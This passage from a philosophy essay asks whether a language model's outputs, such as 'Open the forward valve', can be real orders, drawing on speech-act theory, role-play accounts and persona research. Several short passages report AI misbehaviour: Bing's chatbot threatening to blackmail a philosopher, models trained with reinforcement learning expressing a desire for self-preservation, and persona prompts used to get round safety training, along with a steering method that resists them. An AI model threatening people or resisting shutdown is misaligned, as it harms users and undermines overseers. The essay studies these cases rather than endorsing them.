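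In setting A, the captain's line could therefore be part of a pretended report that serves a real invitation to imagine it. Under Currie's definition, that invitation requires someone with the right intentions. Under García-Carpintero's definition, it might be enough that the norm applies to the output, but we would still need to explain how a norm can apply to something a machine produces.

As another alternative, Catharine Abell proposed in 2020 that the author of a fiction makes a *declaration*, an act that creates a new social fact. Bergman and Franzén defend their own version of this view. An employer can fire someone by saying "You are fired," and Tolkien similarly made it true in *The Hobbit* that a hobbit lived in a hole. Bergman and Franzén set aside what characters say within a story, but their account extends to it easily. By writing the captain's line, the novelist makes it true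 in the story that the captain gave an order.

The novelist's act then differs from the captain's in two ways. First, a captain can give an order insincerely, but a novelist can't insincerely make something true in her own novel, just as nobody can insincerely open a meeting. Second, the captain needs authority over his mate, while the novelist needs authority over the story, so a stranger who writes a new sentence about hobbits doesn't add a fact to *The Hobbit*.

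A word drawn by sampling can't turn out to be wrong. This was awkward for the first view, but it fits the declaration account, because a declaration is supposed to bring about what it describes. It is harder to say who has authority over the log. If the user dislikes "Close", she can delete it and run the model again, and then the captain never said it. Arguably the user makes things true in the story by choosing which lines to keep. Bergman and Franzén expect the rules about this authority to vary between cultures and change over time, so there may be no settled answer yet for stories that people write with a model.

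In the abstract of a later talk, García-Carpintero says that he used to class making fiction as a directive. He questions the declaration account and considers whether making fiction might instead be a kind of constative act, a class that includes assertion. On all of these accounts, the author performs a real speech act when she writes the captain's line, but she doesn't order anyone to open a valve. If she gives a directive, it is a directive to imagine.

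### The model as an improviser

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous author Janus, reaches a similar view from the technical side. It compares a language model to a law of physics, which applies equally to people with opposite aims and to objects with no aims. In the same way, a model trained on prediction can continue a ship's log with a captain trying to save the ship or a stoker trying to sink her, without favouring either. The general claim, which Janus calls the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives.

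Janus also suggests that characters are "implicitly puppeteered by a virtual author" with intentions of its own. For example, an ambitious villain tends to fail through an oversight, because that is how such stories go. The captain's line therefore has at least three possible sources: the network, the virtual author and the captain. In Searle's terms, the pretender would have to be the virtual author, because the captain means what he says within the story and Janus compares the network to a law, not a mind. But a reader forms an idea of the virtual author by interpreting the text, much as she might with the anonymous author of a novel. It is not clear that the virtual author exists in a way that would let it pretend.

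Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea into an account of role-play. They compare a model to an improvising actor rather than one in a scripted play, who has studied a single character in advance. A model starts with a range of characters that would fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot doesn't pick anything, and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If she then regenerates that last response, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which it couldn't do if it had picked one at the start.

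A similar test would work on the captain. After he says "Open the forward valve", the user asks him why, and he replies that the pump has failed. She regenerates the reply, and this time he says the forward tank is about to burst. If both reasons fit the log and neither was settled when he gave the order, it would be hard to say he gave it for a reason.

Shanahan and colleagues mention one limit of the argument, which is that a chatbot could write down its chosen object in a monologue the user doesn't see. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning could already include a captain's reason. G. and Lindsey's experiments also suggest that a post-trained model sometimes selects a topic before producing its first word. In such cases, generating the answer again from the same notes might give the same reason every time.

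Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no authentic voice. With a dialogue agent, they write, "it is role-play all the way down", and no hidden schemer plays the characters for its own ends. On their view, users who have provoked chatbots into making threats and believed that they were seeing the model's real character were mistaken.

Role-play differs here from pretence as Searle understands it. An actor can step out of his part and ask for a glass of water, and everyone knows he means it. Searle describes storytelling as *parasitic* on serious speech, meaning that storytelling couldn't exist without serious speech. If everything a model produces is role-play, the model has no serious speech of its own to contrast with it, though the people who wrote its training text produced plenty. The assistant's "Restart the router" would then have the same standing as the captain's "Open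 the forward valve", even though the user with the broken router isn't playing a game.

Shanahan and colleagues also say that it makes little sense to literally attribute intentions to a dialogue agent, and Searle thinks that nobody can pretend without an intention. Their claim that a model plays a role is therefore weaker than the claim that it pretends in Searle's sense. They offer role-play as a metaphor, to be used alongside others, so that people can describe a chatbot in everyday psychological words without being misled. A footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes their proposal as a way to use human-like language "with a degree of impunity".

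The user could also be the one pretending. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) reports Fintan Mallory's suggestion that people who use chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe. Users may treat a chatbot's strings of words as assertions about the world, much as a child treats a couch as a fire engine, and they need not be conscious of pretending. This account avoids any question about the model's intentions. It suits the reader in setting A well, but it is less convincing for the engineer in setting B. Unlike the child, who doesn't expect to put out a real fire, the engineer expects to lower the pressure in a real tank. If she opens the valve because she makes believe that someone has told her to, it is hard to see how her make-believe differs from taking the advice.

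### Role-play with tools

Shanahan and colleagues warn at the end of their paper that a dialogue agent's role-play has real consequences if the agent can send email, post on social media or use a bank account. A user deceived into sending real money to a real account will take little comfort in hearing that the agent was only playing a part. In such cases, they write, the distinction between acting for oneself and merely role-playing it "starts to look a little moot".

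The difference between pretending to do something and doing it matters for deciding whether anyone gave an order, though it may not matter to a victim. An actor who fires what he believes is a stage pistol can kill someone while only pretending to commit murder. Similarly, the valve in setting C opens even if the captain's order was only part of a story, so pretence doesn't make it safe to connect the model's output to the valve.

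*Simulators*, like the role-play paper, is mainly about base models. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that Janus wrote it just before ChatGPT's release, and advises readers to think of the models of early 2022. Despite their doubts about fine-tuning, Shanahan and colleagues thought role-play would remain a useful way to describe fine-tuned models. They mention experiments by Ethan Perez and others in which some forms of reinforcement learning made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. They thought taking such a desire literally was no less a mistake with a fine-tuned model than with a base model.

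A year later, in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) wrote that engineers can narrow the gap between role-play and "the real thing". An agent that can check its words against the outside world has a better claim to beliefs than one that can't. Some agents make plans on a user's behalf and carry them out by sending emails and buying things. In that narrow context, he finds "little to distinguish role play from authenticity", because the emails and purchases are real and the agent achieves its goals. In his view, such an agent still has no needs or desires of its own, not even to help the user, and if it says that it wants to survive, this is "mere" role-play. He thinks a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might eventually narrow that gap too.

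Shanahan's distinction between goals and desires matters for directives because the essential condition requires an attempt and the sincerity condition requires a wish. Suppose an assistant is arranging a user's payments and emails a supplier, "Please send the invoice by Friday." If the email is a step in the assistant's plan to pay the bill, the assistant seems to be trying to get the supplier to do something. According to Shanahan, it doesn't want the invoice, but a directive with no wish behind it is still a directive, like the order from the officer who privately hopes that the cadet will stay. The assistant may therefore have made a real request, or it may only have passed on the user's request, as a secretary might. The sea captain in setting A is different because his line is not a step in any plan to get a real valve opened.

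## Third view: nobody is there to give an order or to pretend to

The second view requires someone to do the pretending, and the third view is that there is no one. The captain doesn't exist, the model has no intentions, and "Open the forward valve" is on the screen only because a program computed some probabilities and drew words from them. Many philosophers hold a view close to this. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports that writers tend to argue either that language models can't perform speech acts at all or that they can perform only assertions, and both positions rule out orders.

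Most of the detailed arguments, however, are about assertion. Asserting and ordering require different things of a speaker, so an argument that machines can't assert might not show that they can't give orders.

### Speaking as a kind of action

In 2024 the philosopher Reto Gubelmann published what his title calls a "Kantian-cum-pragmatist case" against speech acts by language models. In outline:

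1. To perform a speech act is to act.
2. Nothing acts unless it pursues a goal of its own.
3. A language model is a mechanism that people built, and it has no goals of its own.
4. So a language model performs no speech acts.

The third premise is Kantian. A watch serves its makers' purposes, while a living thing keeps itself going and has purposes of its own. On this argument, a language model is like the watch. Gubelmann's title includes the words "for now", so he doesn't rule out that machines will one day be different.

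In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) illustrate why assertion requires an intention with the example of ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants haven't asserted anything, because they weren't trying to say anything. Likewise, if they had spelled out "Turn back", a walker who turned back wouldn't have been obeying them.

Gubelmann's argument is about action in general, so it applies to orders without change. It may fit orders better than it fits assertions, since a directive has to be an attempt, and only an agent can attempt anything.

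The second premise is the easiest to attack. If a corporal shouts "Halt!" because the sergeant told him to, he has given an order, even though the goal is the sergeant's and the corporal doesn't care whether the recruits halt. Gubelmann could reply that the corporal has made the goal his own, perhaps to stay out of trouble, and that a model can't do this. That reply is plausible for a base model that continues a ship's log, but less clearly right for an assistant that works through a plan on a user's behalf.

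Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" without autonomous agency, but they allow that it can take part in tasks structured and limited by a purpose. An assistant that emails a supplier "Please send the invoice by Friday" is taking part in such a task, and the purpose is the user's. The assistant has asked for the invoice if carrying out the user's purpose is enough for asking, but not if it also needs a purpose of its own.

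### Understanding other minds

Tiehen (2026) argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that a speaker needs intentions about minds, and that models can't have them. He takes no position on whether models have intentions at all.

He begins with some church records from Murcia, in Spain. In these records, which run from 1600 to 1836, any one day was 71 per cent more likely to be wet if the church had held prayers for rain during the month before. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains the pattern. In Murcia a long dry spell tends to bring on rain, and it also makes people pray. Anyone who has the records can use prayer to predict rain, but they don't settle whether praying would help. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with an operator called *do*:

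P(rain | prayer) > P(rain) does not imply P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

The expression P(rain | prayer) is the probability of rain given that one has observed a prayer. The expression with *do* is the probability of rain if one intervenes and makes a prayer happen. Pearl holds that no system can work out the effects of interventions from observed frequencies alone. It has to start with some causal assumptions, and standard deep learning models, he says, start with none. Tiehen builds on this:

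1. Language models learn only statistical associations, so they don't understand causes.
2. To understand beliefs, wishes and intentions, one needs a theory of what causes them and what they cause. (Psychologists call this a *theory of mind*.)
3. So language models don't understand beliefs, wishes or intentions.
4. A speaker must intend the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention.
5. So language models perform no speech acts.

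Tiehen himself applies the argument to directives. He imagines a church in Murcia that answers prayer requests with a chatbot, which produces "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a drought. The chatbot's output could exactly match a human employee's. Tiehen calls it a "prayer parrot" and denies that it prays, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond to them.

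The argument is weaker for orders than for assertions. On the definition Tiehen adapts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, someone who asserts that it is raining intends to cause a belief, so she needs the concept of belief whether or not she must also intend her hearer to recognise her intention. Someone who gives an order intends to cause an action, so only the fourth premise requires her to think about minds, and that premise isn't obviously true of every command. A man who tells his dog to sit wants it to sit, but he needn't intend the dog to recognise his intention. Philosophers who accept the fourth premise would have to say that he is setting off a trained response rather than commanding the dog.

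Tiehen points out that his argument would not apply to models under some theories of speech acts. *Expressionists* hold that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and a speaker might express a belief without having any concept of belief. Similarly, an order would express the speaker's wish. The case for models is weaker here, because there is more reason to credit them with something like beliefs than with anything like wishes.

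The first premise is open to doubt for current systems. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers reject it, and he assumes Pearl's view to see what follows. Pearl's limit applies to a system that only observes, but during reinforcement learning a model produces an output and the training program scores it, and an agent with tools runs an instruction and receives the result. Both are much closer to making a prayer happen than to reading about one in the records. Experiments are needed to determine whether models learn about causes this way.

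Some psychologists also hold a rival to the second premise. They think that people understand others by simulating them, using their own minds as the model. Tiehen sets this theory aside, but it might apply to a system that people already describe as a simulator.

Tests of theory of mind seem to count against Tiehen. In a study by Winnie Street and others, GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of sixth-order questions correctly, against 82 per cent for human adults. A sixth-order question is about what one person knows that another believes that a third wants, and so on through six levels. Tiehen replies that although beliefs can't be seen, words like "believe" appear in text, so a model can learn their patterns and answer the questions without any theory of what goes on in people's heads.

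To support this reply, he suggests a different test. A system that understood minds ought to use that understanding constantly, pleading, threatening, lying and trading information to get what it wants. He finds little sign of this. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it didn't follow up on the threat or seem to want anything.

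However, this test depends on a model's goals as well as its understanding of people. A good butler may understand a household perfectly and never blackmail anyone. If a model has no goals of its own, as Gubelmann thinks, it wouldn't threaten people even if it understood them. The Bing example is also old, from a time when chatbots had few ways to follow up a threat. Tiehen accepts that later experiments on deception by models may bear on his argument.

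### What a child learns and a model does not

Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, compare how people and language models learn language. A child first aims to bring about some change she would like, not to predict the next word. Much of her early talk consists of requests, which she adjusts until they work, and she becomes good at predicting what people will say only later. A language model starts with prediction, and Rosen and Dale regard training on human feedback as more prediction, adjusted for what the raters find acceptable. They see nothing in this training that would teach a model to use words intentionally, and they ask anyone who thinks otherwise for extraordinary evidence.

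This argument easily carries over to orders, because its main evidence is about requests. A child who asks for a book wanted it before she spoke. A reward after training may look a little like the book she gets, but it raises the probability of similar outputs whether or not the model wanted anything.

The argument is weaker as proof that intentions are absent. It shows that training doesn't require them, but a system can acquire abilities that its training didn't require. Rosen and Dale treat the absence of intention as a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until evidence overturns it, so their conclusion depends on how much evidence one asks for.

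Rosen and Dale then used this assumption in an experiment. They collected 179 comments from Reddit forums about Star Wars, Star Trek and dogs, with 4,045 human replies, and had GPT-3.5 generate 537 replies to the same comments. For each reply, they measured how much of the original comment a reader could recover from it. The model's replies stayed closer to the comments. After controlling for the forum, the author and other factors, they estimated the difference at 2.71 bits and interpreted it as the contribution of illocutionary intent.

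That reading is right only if intention is the main difference between the two groups of writers. The Reddit users had chosen to reply, and could make a joke or change the subject. The model had instructions to reply to a particular comment in at most one paragraph, and post-training favours replies that stick to the point. A polite person with the same instructions might have produced similar numbers. Rosen and Dale acknowledge that we can learn very little about language models from the result, since they set out to study people.

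### Pretending also takes an intention

Rosen and Dale's instructions to the model start with the words "Pretend that you are a community member". If they are right about models, it could not have done so. Searle thinks that nobody can pretend without intending to, so the premise that was supposed to show that models give no orders also shows that they don't pretend to give any:

1. Whoever pretends to give an order intends to pretend.
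2. A language model has no intentions.
3. So a language model doesn't pretend to give orders.

Shanahan and colleagues accept something like the second premise, so they can only speak of role-play as a metaphor. If the captain's line isn't a real order because there are no intentions behind it, then it can't be a pretended order either.

Tiehen reaches the same conclusion without denying that models have intentions. A small child who knows nothing about voting can drop a piece of paper into a box, but she can't pretend to vote. If giving an order partly means trying to get someone to recognise an intention, and a model has no concept of intention, then it can copy the wording of orders but can't pretend to give one.

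*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that an expression has many possible interpretations and that only the speaker's intentions and other attitudes can select one. It concludes that because models lack these attitudes, their outputs have no meaning. This would put in doubt even the utterance act, which Searle thought a novelist really performs when writing fiction. Tiehen, however, grants that a model can utter the sentence "It is raining" and that the sentence has its ordinary English meaning, whoever or whatever produced it. The third view doesn't depend on the outputs being meaningless. The engineer can understand "Open the forward valve", and the only question is whether anyone ordered her to open it.

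A defender of the second view can point out that chatbots seem to switch between pretending and speaking in earnest. Williams and Bayne mention that researchers complain when a model states falsehoods as facts, but not when it produces them after being asked for a short story. But the difference could lie in what the user asked for and how she reads the answer.

### Looking for the missing speaker

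"The speaker" can mean several people. In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles. The *animator* produces the words, the *author* chooses them, and the *principal* is the person whose position they express and whom they commit. For example, a press secretary (the animator) may read out a statement that a speechwriter (the author) drafted for a president (the principal). A ship's messenger may likewise deliver an order that the first officer worded for the captain. A mate who ignores it disobeys the captain, not the messenger.

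An order needs above all a principal with the authority to give it, and pretence needs an author who intends it. A novelist can write "Open the forward valve" although nobody is really giving that order, but she has to know that she is making it up.

The simulator, meaning the network and its sampling loop, is clearly the animator of a model's output. It might also be a kind of author. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer what sort of agent probably wrote the text so far. Its representation of that agent's intentions influences what it produces next, much as a person's own intentions would. In the ship's log, however, the model represents the intentions of the captain, who wants to save the ship, not to entertain readers with a made-up order.

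*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) compares the simulator's generation of text to a speech act in a minimal sense, because each output changes the conditions under which the model produces later ones. This is more like writing oneself a note than giving an engineer an order. The paper adds that an output's consequences may matter very differently to a model and to the people they affect.

The user is a better candidate for the pretender, because she certainly has intentions. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe that the user plays. Mallory draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, for whom a *prop* is an object that determines what the players should imagine. Nobody needs to have intended the prop for the game. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the banana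 farmer's intentions don't matter. Walton's own example is a rock whose cracks happen to spell out a story about three bears, which people could enjoy like any other story.

Mallory tests this on ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that the program could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing along and wanted privacy, as someone crying at the theatre might.

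Make-believe of this kind can also teach people about the real world. A person who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her listener to imagine Italy as a boot, which teaches him where the town is. Mallory calls this *prop-oriented* make-believe, and thinks people do something similar when they "ask" a calculator for a sum. The engineer in setting B could likewise be learning what sailors do about a rising tank by imagining a captain. If she opens the valve, she is relying on an instrument, and no one has told her to do anything.

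This explains well how a sensible person can use a chatbot without believing that it speaks. It doesn't defend the second view, though, because the user is at most pretending to receive an order, not to give one. It also doesn't cover every case. Mallory accepts that a person who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it human, isn't playing a game, and in setting C there is no reader to imagine anything. Williams and Bayne also object that Mallory's account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. He accepts this, and says that better chatbots are like video-game characters with more expressive faces, more convincing but no more real.

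The company that runs the model could be the principal. The philosopher Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. He compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to a shop for flour. She says the words, but he is the one asking for flour. The example is a request, so the idea applies to directives at least as well as to assertions.

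The proxy account works only if somebody sent the girl. Williams and Bayne mention a case from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for all of them. A driver who gets a fine has to pay it, and she knows whom to complain to. By contrast, nobody at the company behind a general chatbot decided that this engineer should open this valve, or even knew that the sentence existed. The company can't have been pretending to give the order either, because, unlike a novelist, it didn't know what had been written.

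The proxy account has a further difficulty when the proxy has some freedom. Williams and Bayne report an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that a proxy who only reads out a script asserts nothing, while one who interprets the principal's wishes makes assertions herself. The same goes for orders. If a captain tells his aide "Make the ship safe", and the aide decides to tell the mate "Open the forward valve", she has given an order on the captain's authority. A chatbot that chooses its own wording is more like the aide than a proxy who reads out a script, so defenders of the proxy account have to explain how a chatbot can give orders, which is the question the account was supposed to avoid.

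Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also thinks that proxy accounts leave a gap in responsibility. A speech act creates a responsibility that one party owes to another, and he thinks this responsibility would best fit the chatbot itself. We must then either deny that chatbots speak, as the third view does, or broaden what we mean by responsibility.

The remaining candidate for the pretender is the character. The captain can't be pretending, because within the story he is giving a real order. But suppose a user asks an ordinary assistant to play a ship's captain. If the assistant is a speaker, it could be pretending to be the captain, as an actor does, and could stop when she asks. If the assistant is itself only a role, we still have to ask who is playing the assistant.

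### Whether the assistant is stable enough to be a speaker

According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, which the first view drew on, a model learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the assistant began as one character among others, though it may be the only one that regularly addresses a real person about her real affairs.

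*The Assistant Axis* looked for this character inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and generated 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the model's internal activity over the answers to get a list of numbers, or *vector*, for each role. Then they looked for the main ways the vectors differed.

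In all three models, the largest difference was between fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, and professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' usual assistant was close to the professional end. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between a model's average activity as the assistant and its average activity in the other roles.

They also changed a model's behaviour by adding to its activity along this axis. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed two base models towards the assistant, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The assistant therefore seems to be built partly from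 helpful human characters the models had already learned.

The models were also easy to move away from the assistant. The researchers used other AI systems to play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position.

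To prevent drift, the researchers used *activation capping*:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the activity measures 7, the formula doesn't change it, and if it measures 2, the formula adds 3 to bring it up to 5. With this correction at several layers, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60 per cent fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round their safety training, and they did no worse on tests of ability. None of the three models studied was a leading one at the time, and none was trained to reason before answering, so current assistants may be steadier.

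Stability matters for orders because people go back to the person who gave the order. If a captain orders a valve open at noon, the mate can ask him at one o'clock whether to close it, and can hold him to what he said. A persona that changes with the latest message makes a poor principal, although people also act differently depending on who they are with.

But a persona needs more than stability to give an order. Mallory notes that Siri stayed the same character while Apple replaced the software underneath, so a persona can even outlast the system that produces it. Sherlock Holmes's character is more stable than most people's, yet he has never given anyone an order outside a story. He can act only through Conan Doyle, who had his own reasons for writing each line.

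Andreas argues that a represented intention can shape a model's output as a real one would, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that there is no author behind the characters with purposes of its own. If both are right, the assistant differs from Holmes in that its represented intentions are the only ones at work in the system, which makes them harder to dismiss as belonging to a mere character. This makes little difference for the captain, whose intentions concern an imaginary valve, but an assistant's "Restart the router" concerns the user's actual router.

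A defender of the third view can answer that a representation of an intention isn't an intention, just as a map of a river isn't wet. But an intention may be more like a calculation than a river, and a thorough enough simulation of a calculation produces the sum. The persona research can't settle which comparison is better. It shows that the assistant has a location in the network and affects the output, but the same would be true of a speaker's character.

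### Proto-orders

Another reply to the third view is that its standards are too specific to humans. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggested in 2021 that theories of assertion are "parochial", and that under more abstract theories machines would count as saying things in some sense. Williams and Bayne think this approach is unlikely to succeed, partly because Cappelen and Dever don't provide such a theory or show that it would be better than the existing ones.

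An abstract theory of orders would have to avoid being too broad. If it defined an order as a signal whose function is to get someone to act, a car's seat-belt alarm would count as giving orders. The alarm even detects whether the driver has complied and keeps chiming until she does.

Williams and Bayne prefer to treat the ability to assert as a matter of degree. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only half understand the word, and she knows little about other people's beliefs or the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-asserter*, by analogy with a child who takes a few hesitant steps but can't quite walk. They put current chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of abilities. A chatbot can defend, explain and withdraw a claim, all of which a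 toddler does badly.

They also answer the usual objections by arguing that understanding and belief come in degrees. A blind person can partly understand the word "red", so a system without senses may partly understand many words. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true, so these states behave somewhat like beliefs.

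Williams and Bayne say that when the same toddler calls out "book!", she is asking for someone to read to her. This is a starting point for a *proto-order*. She is much further along here than she was with "zoo!", because she wants the book, looks to see whether it is coming, and tries again, louder, if it isn't. A chatbot is almost the opposite. It can give excellent reasons for restarting a router and withdraw the advice if the user mentions a power cut, but if the user ignores the advice and closes the window, an ordinary chatbot does nothing. An agent that emails a supplier, checks for the invoice and sends a reminder is more like the toddler in this respect.

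The evidence from inside the network is also weaker for orders. Williams and Bayne cite work by Eric Todd and others on *function vectors*, internal states that make a model carry out a task such as translating English into Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by changing these states, so the states resemble intentions in guiding what the model does. But they guide the model's own output. To try to get someone else to act, a system would also need a state that represents that person's action as something to bring about.

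Butlin and Viebahn think that a speaker can assert something only if she has something to lose when people stop believing her, and that a current chatbot doesn't. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints but still asserts nothing. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks most of the other features of an asserter, such as the ability to explain its readings. That reply also deals with the seat-belt alarm. But a captain who gives foolish orders loses his crew's trust, and this gives them one reason to take his orders seriously. A chatbot that opens the wrong valve faces no similar loss.

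Authority is the hardest part of an order to have partially. A toddler can ask her father to read a book, but she can't order him to, however clearly she speaks. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel accept that statements, and sometimes directives, from conversational systems can serve users' goals, but consider promises and declarations unsuitable. Their view leaves room for useful advice, which requires no authority. So an assistant's output would usually be better called a "proto-request" or "proto-advice" than a "proto-order".

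Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can partly exist, since promising and appointing seem to be all-or-nothing. For assertion, Williams and Bayne's graded account is at least as natural, because people trust a child's reports more as she grows up. The graded account is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether she is under orders. If the engineer leaves the valve shut, either she has disobeyed someone or she hasn't, and she can't disobey a proto-request from an assistant with no authority over her.

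## Fourth view: being taken and acted on makes it an order

On the fourth view, whether words are an order depends on what happens to them afterwards, rather than on whether there is someone behind them, as on the second and third views. If the engineer takes "Open the forward valve" as an order and acts on it, or if a program carries it out, then it is an order, regardless of what happened inside the model.

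Philosophers of language and game theorists have each developed a version of this view. The philosophers write about people who recognise, misread and respond to one another's speech. The game theorists' version covers any signal that reliably changes what a receiver does, so it also applies to monkeys and machines.

### Uptake

Austin thought that an illocutionary act depends on convention and on the hearer. He required an accepted procedure in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The hearer's part is *uptake*, which Austin defined as the hearer's "understanding of the meaning and of the force of the locution" (quoted in McDonald 2021, *Reimagining Illocutionary Force*). The cadet gives uptake when he understands that the officer is ordering him to leave the room. Some acts require more from the hearer. For example,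 a person can't bet a colleague $100 on an election unless the colleague accepts.

An account based on convention seems to suit machines, because a program can follow a procedure without intending anything. Convention can also bind people regardless of what they intend. At a strict auction house, a man who waves to a friend may have made a bid. But Strawson replied to Austin that many speech acts need no such procedure. People can entreat one another without kneeling, for example. Strawson explained force by the speaker's intention and the hearer's ability to recognise it, which leads back to the third view.

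McDonald argues that uptake is necessary. Suppose a man tells a friend "I promise to pay you £5" and never pays. Her anger makes sense only if he conveyed something to her that put him under an obligation, and merely expressing an intention to promise wouldn't have done that. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Bird thinks that people can invite, surrender or refuse even if their audience doesn't grasp it. Some orders look similar, since a recruit who never reads the noticeboard is still bound by the standing orders on it. A defender of uptake can answer that the uptake comes from everyone else in the barracks, who treat the notice as binding.

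McDonald also distinguishes two theories of what uptake does. On the *ratification theory*, the speaker's intention determines which act she is attempting, and the hearer completes the act by recognising that intention. If a language model has no intentions, the hearer has nothing to ratify, so this theory can't explain how the model's output could be an order. The fourth view therefore depends on the *constitution theory*, on which the hearer's interpretation determines the force of the utterance, even against the speaker's intention.

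### Orders that turn into requests

The best-known case for something like the constitution theory comes from Kukla's *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014). Celia manages a factory floor, and her job authorises her to give orders. She phrases them in the normal way, but her mostly male workers aren't used to taking orders from a woman there and hear them as requests. In Townsend's retelling, in *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities*, the workers may ignore her without offering any excuse. When they do comply, they may be annoyed that she isn't grateful, because they think they have done her a favour rather than obeyed an order. Kukla concludes that Celia has in fact made requests.

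This view rests on the idea that a speech act gets its force from how it changes what people are disposed to do. In Townsend's example, if the owner of a pot plant renames it "Greg" and everyone goes on calling it "Jermaine", something has gone wrong with the renaming.

Townsend applies the idea to Uluṟu, a large rock in central Australia whose owners, the Aṉangu, forbid visitors to climb it. An Aṉangu elder said in a 2004 visitor guide, "You shouldn't climb it!" The government agency that helped run the park maintained the handrails until the route closed in 2019, and tour operators presented the climb as a personal choice. In Townsend's view, the agency and the operators turned an order into a gentle request by responding this way.

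One could instead say that the Aṉangu gave an order and the tourists disobeyed it. This would make it easier to explain what the tourists did wrong, since turning down a request breaks no obligation.

Even if Kukla and Townsend are right, their cases are the reverse of the captain's line. Celia and the Aṉangu elder have authority and try to give orders, which their hearers turn into something weaker. On the fourth view, hearers would have to turn words into an order when no one was trying to give one.

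Townsend's account of group speech is more useful for that. A company can announce a product without having a mind. It needs a recognised arrangement, such as a spokesperson, and people who treat the spokesperson's words as the company's. Townsend also mentions Grace Paterson's proposal that the speaker of an act is whoever the act makes responsible. Suppose an AI system tells a night shift to open a valve, and the shipping company has agreed to answer for the system's instructions. On Paterson's proposal, the shift has received an order from the company rather than the model.

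McDonald rejects both the ratification and the constitution theory. On her *collaboration theory*, an utterance is an order if and only if:

1. the hearer communicates to the speaker that she takes it as an order, and
2. the speaker then communicates that he accepts this.

Celia hasn't made a request if she corrects her workers, but perhaps she has if she doesn't. The engineer's exchange seems to fit the theory too, since she types "Right, opening it now," and the model continues with "Good. Watch the gauge." But the second condition requires the speaker to *communicate* acceptance, and whether a model communicates anything is part of the dispute. The theory is more useful for determining which act a speaker performed than whether there was a speaker.

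If the hearer helps to make the act, it can't be complete when the speaker stops talking. Kukla raised this as a problem for earlier uptake theorists, since an illocutionary act is supposed to be something one does *in* speaking. *The Power of the Interlocutor*, a 2026 conference abstract, responds that the act lies partly in the hearer's uptake, which makes hearers "authors, not merely gatekeepers". On this view, a line of a model's output could sit in a file for a month and become an order when someone acted on it.

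### Orders by email

In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives an email containing an order has really been given an order. Until recently the answer would probably have been yes. Now a language model may have written the email, and he thinks this creates a dilemma.

One option is to recognise orders, promises and offers only when we know a person wrote them. This keeps the traditional requirement that the speaker intend the speech act, but since we often can't know who wrote an email, we would lose much of our ability to give orders online. Another option is to treat the model's messages as full orders. We would then have to give up that requirement, and we might have to accept that people, too, can perform speech acts without intending to.

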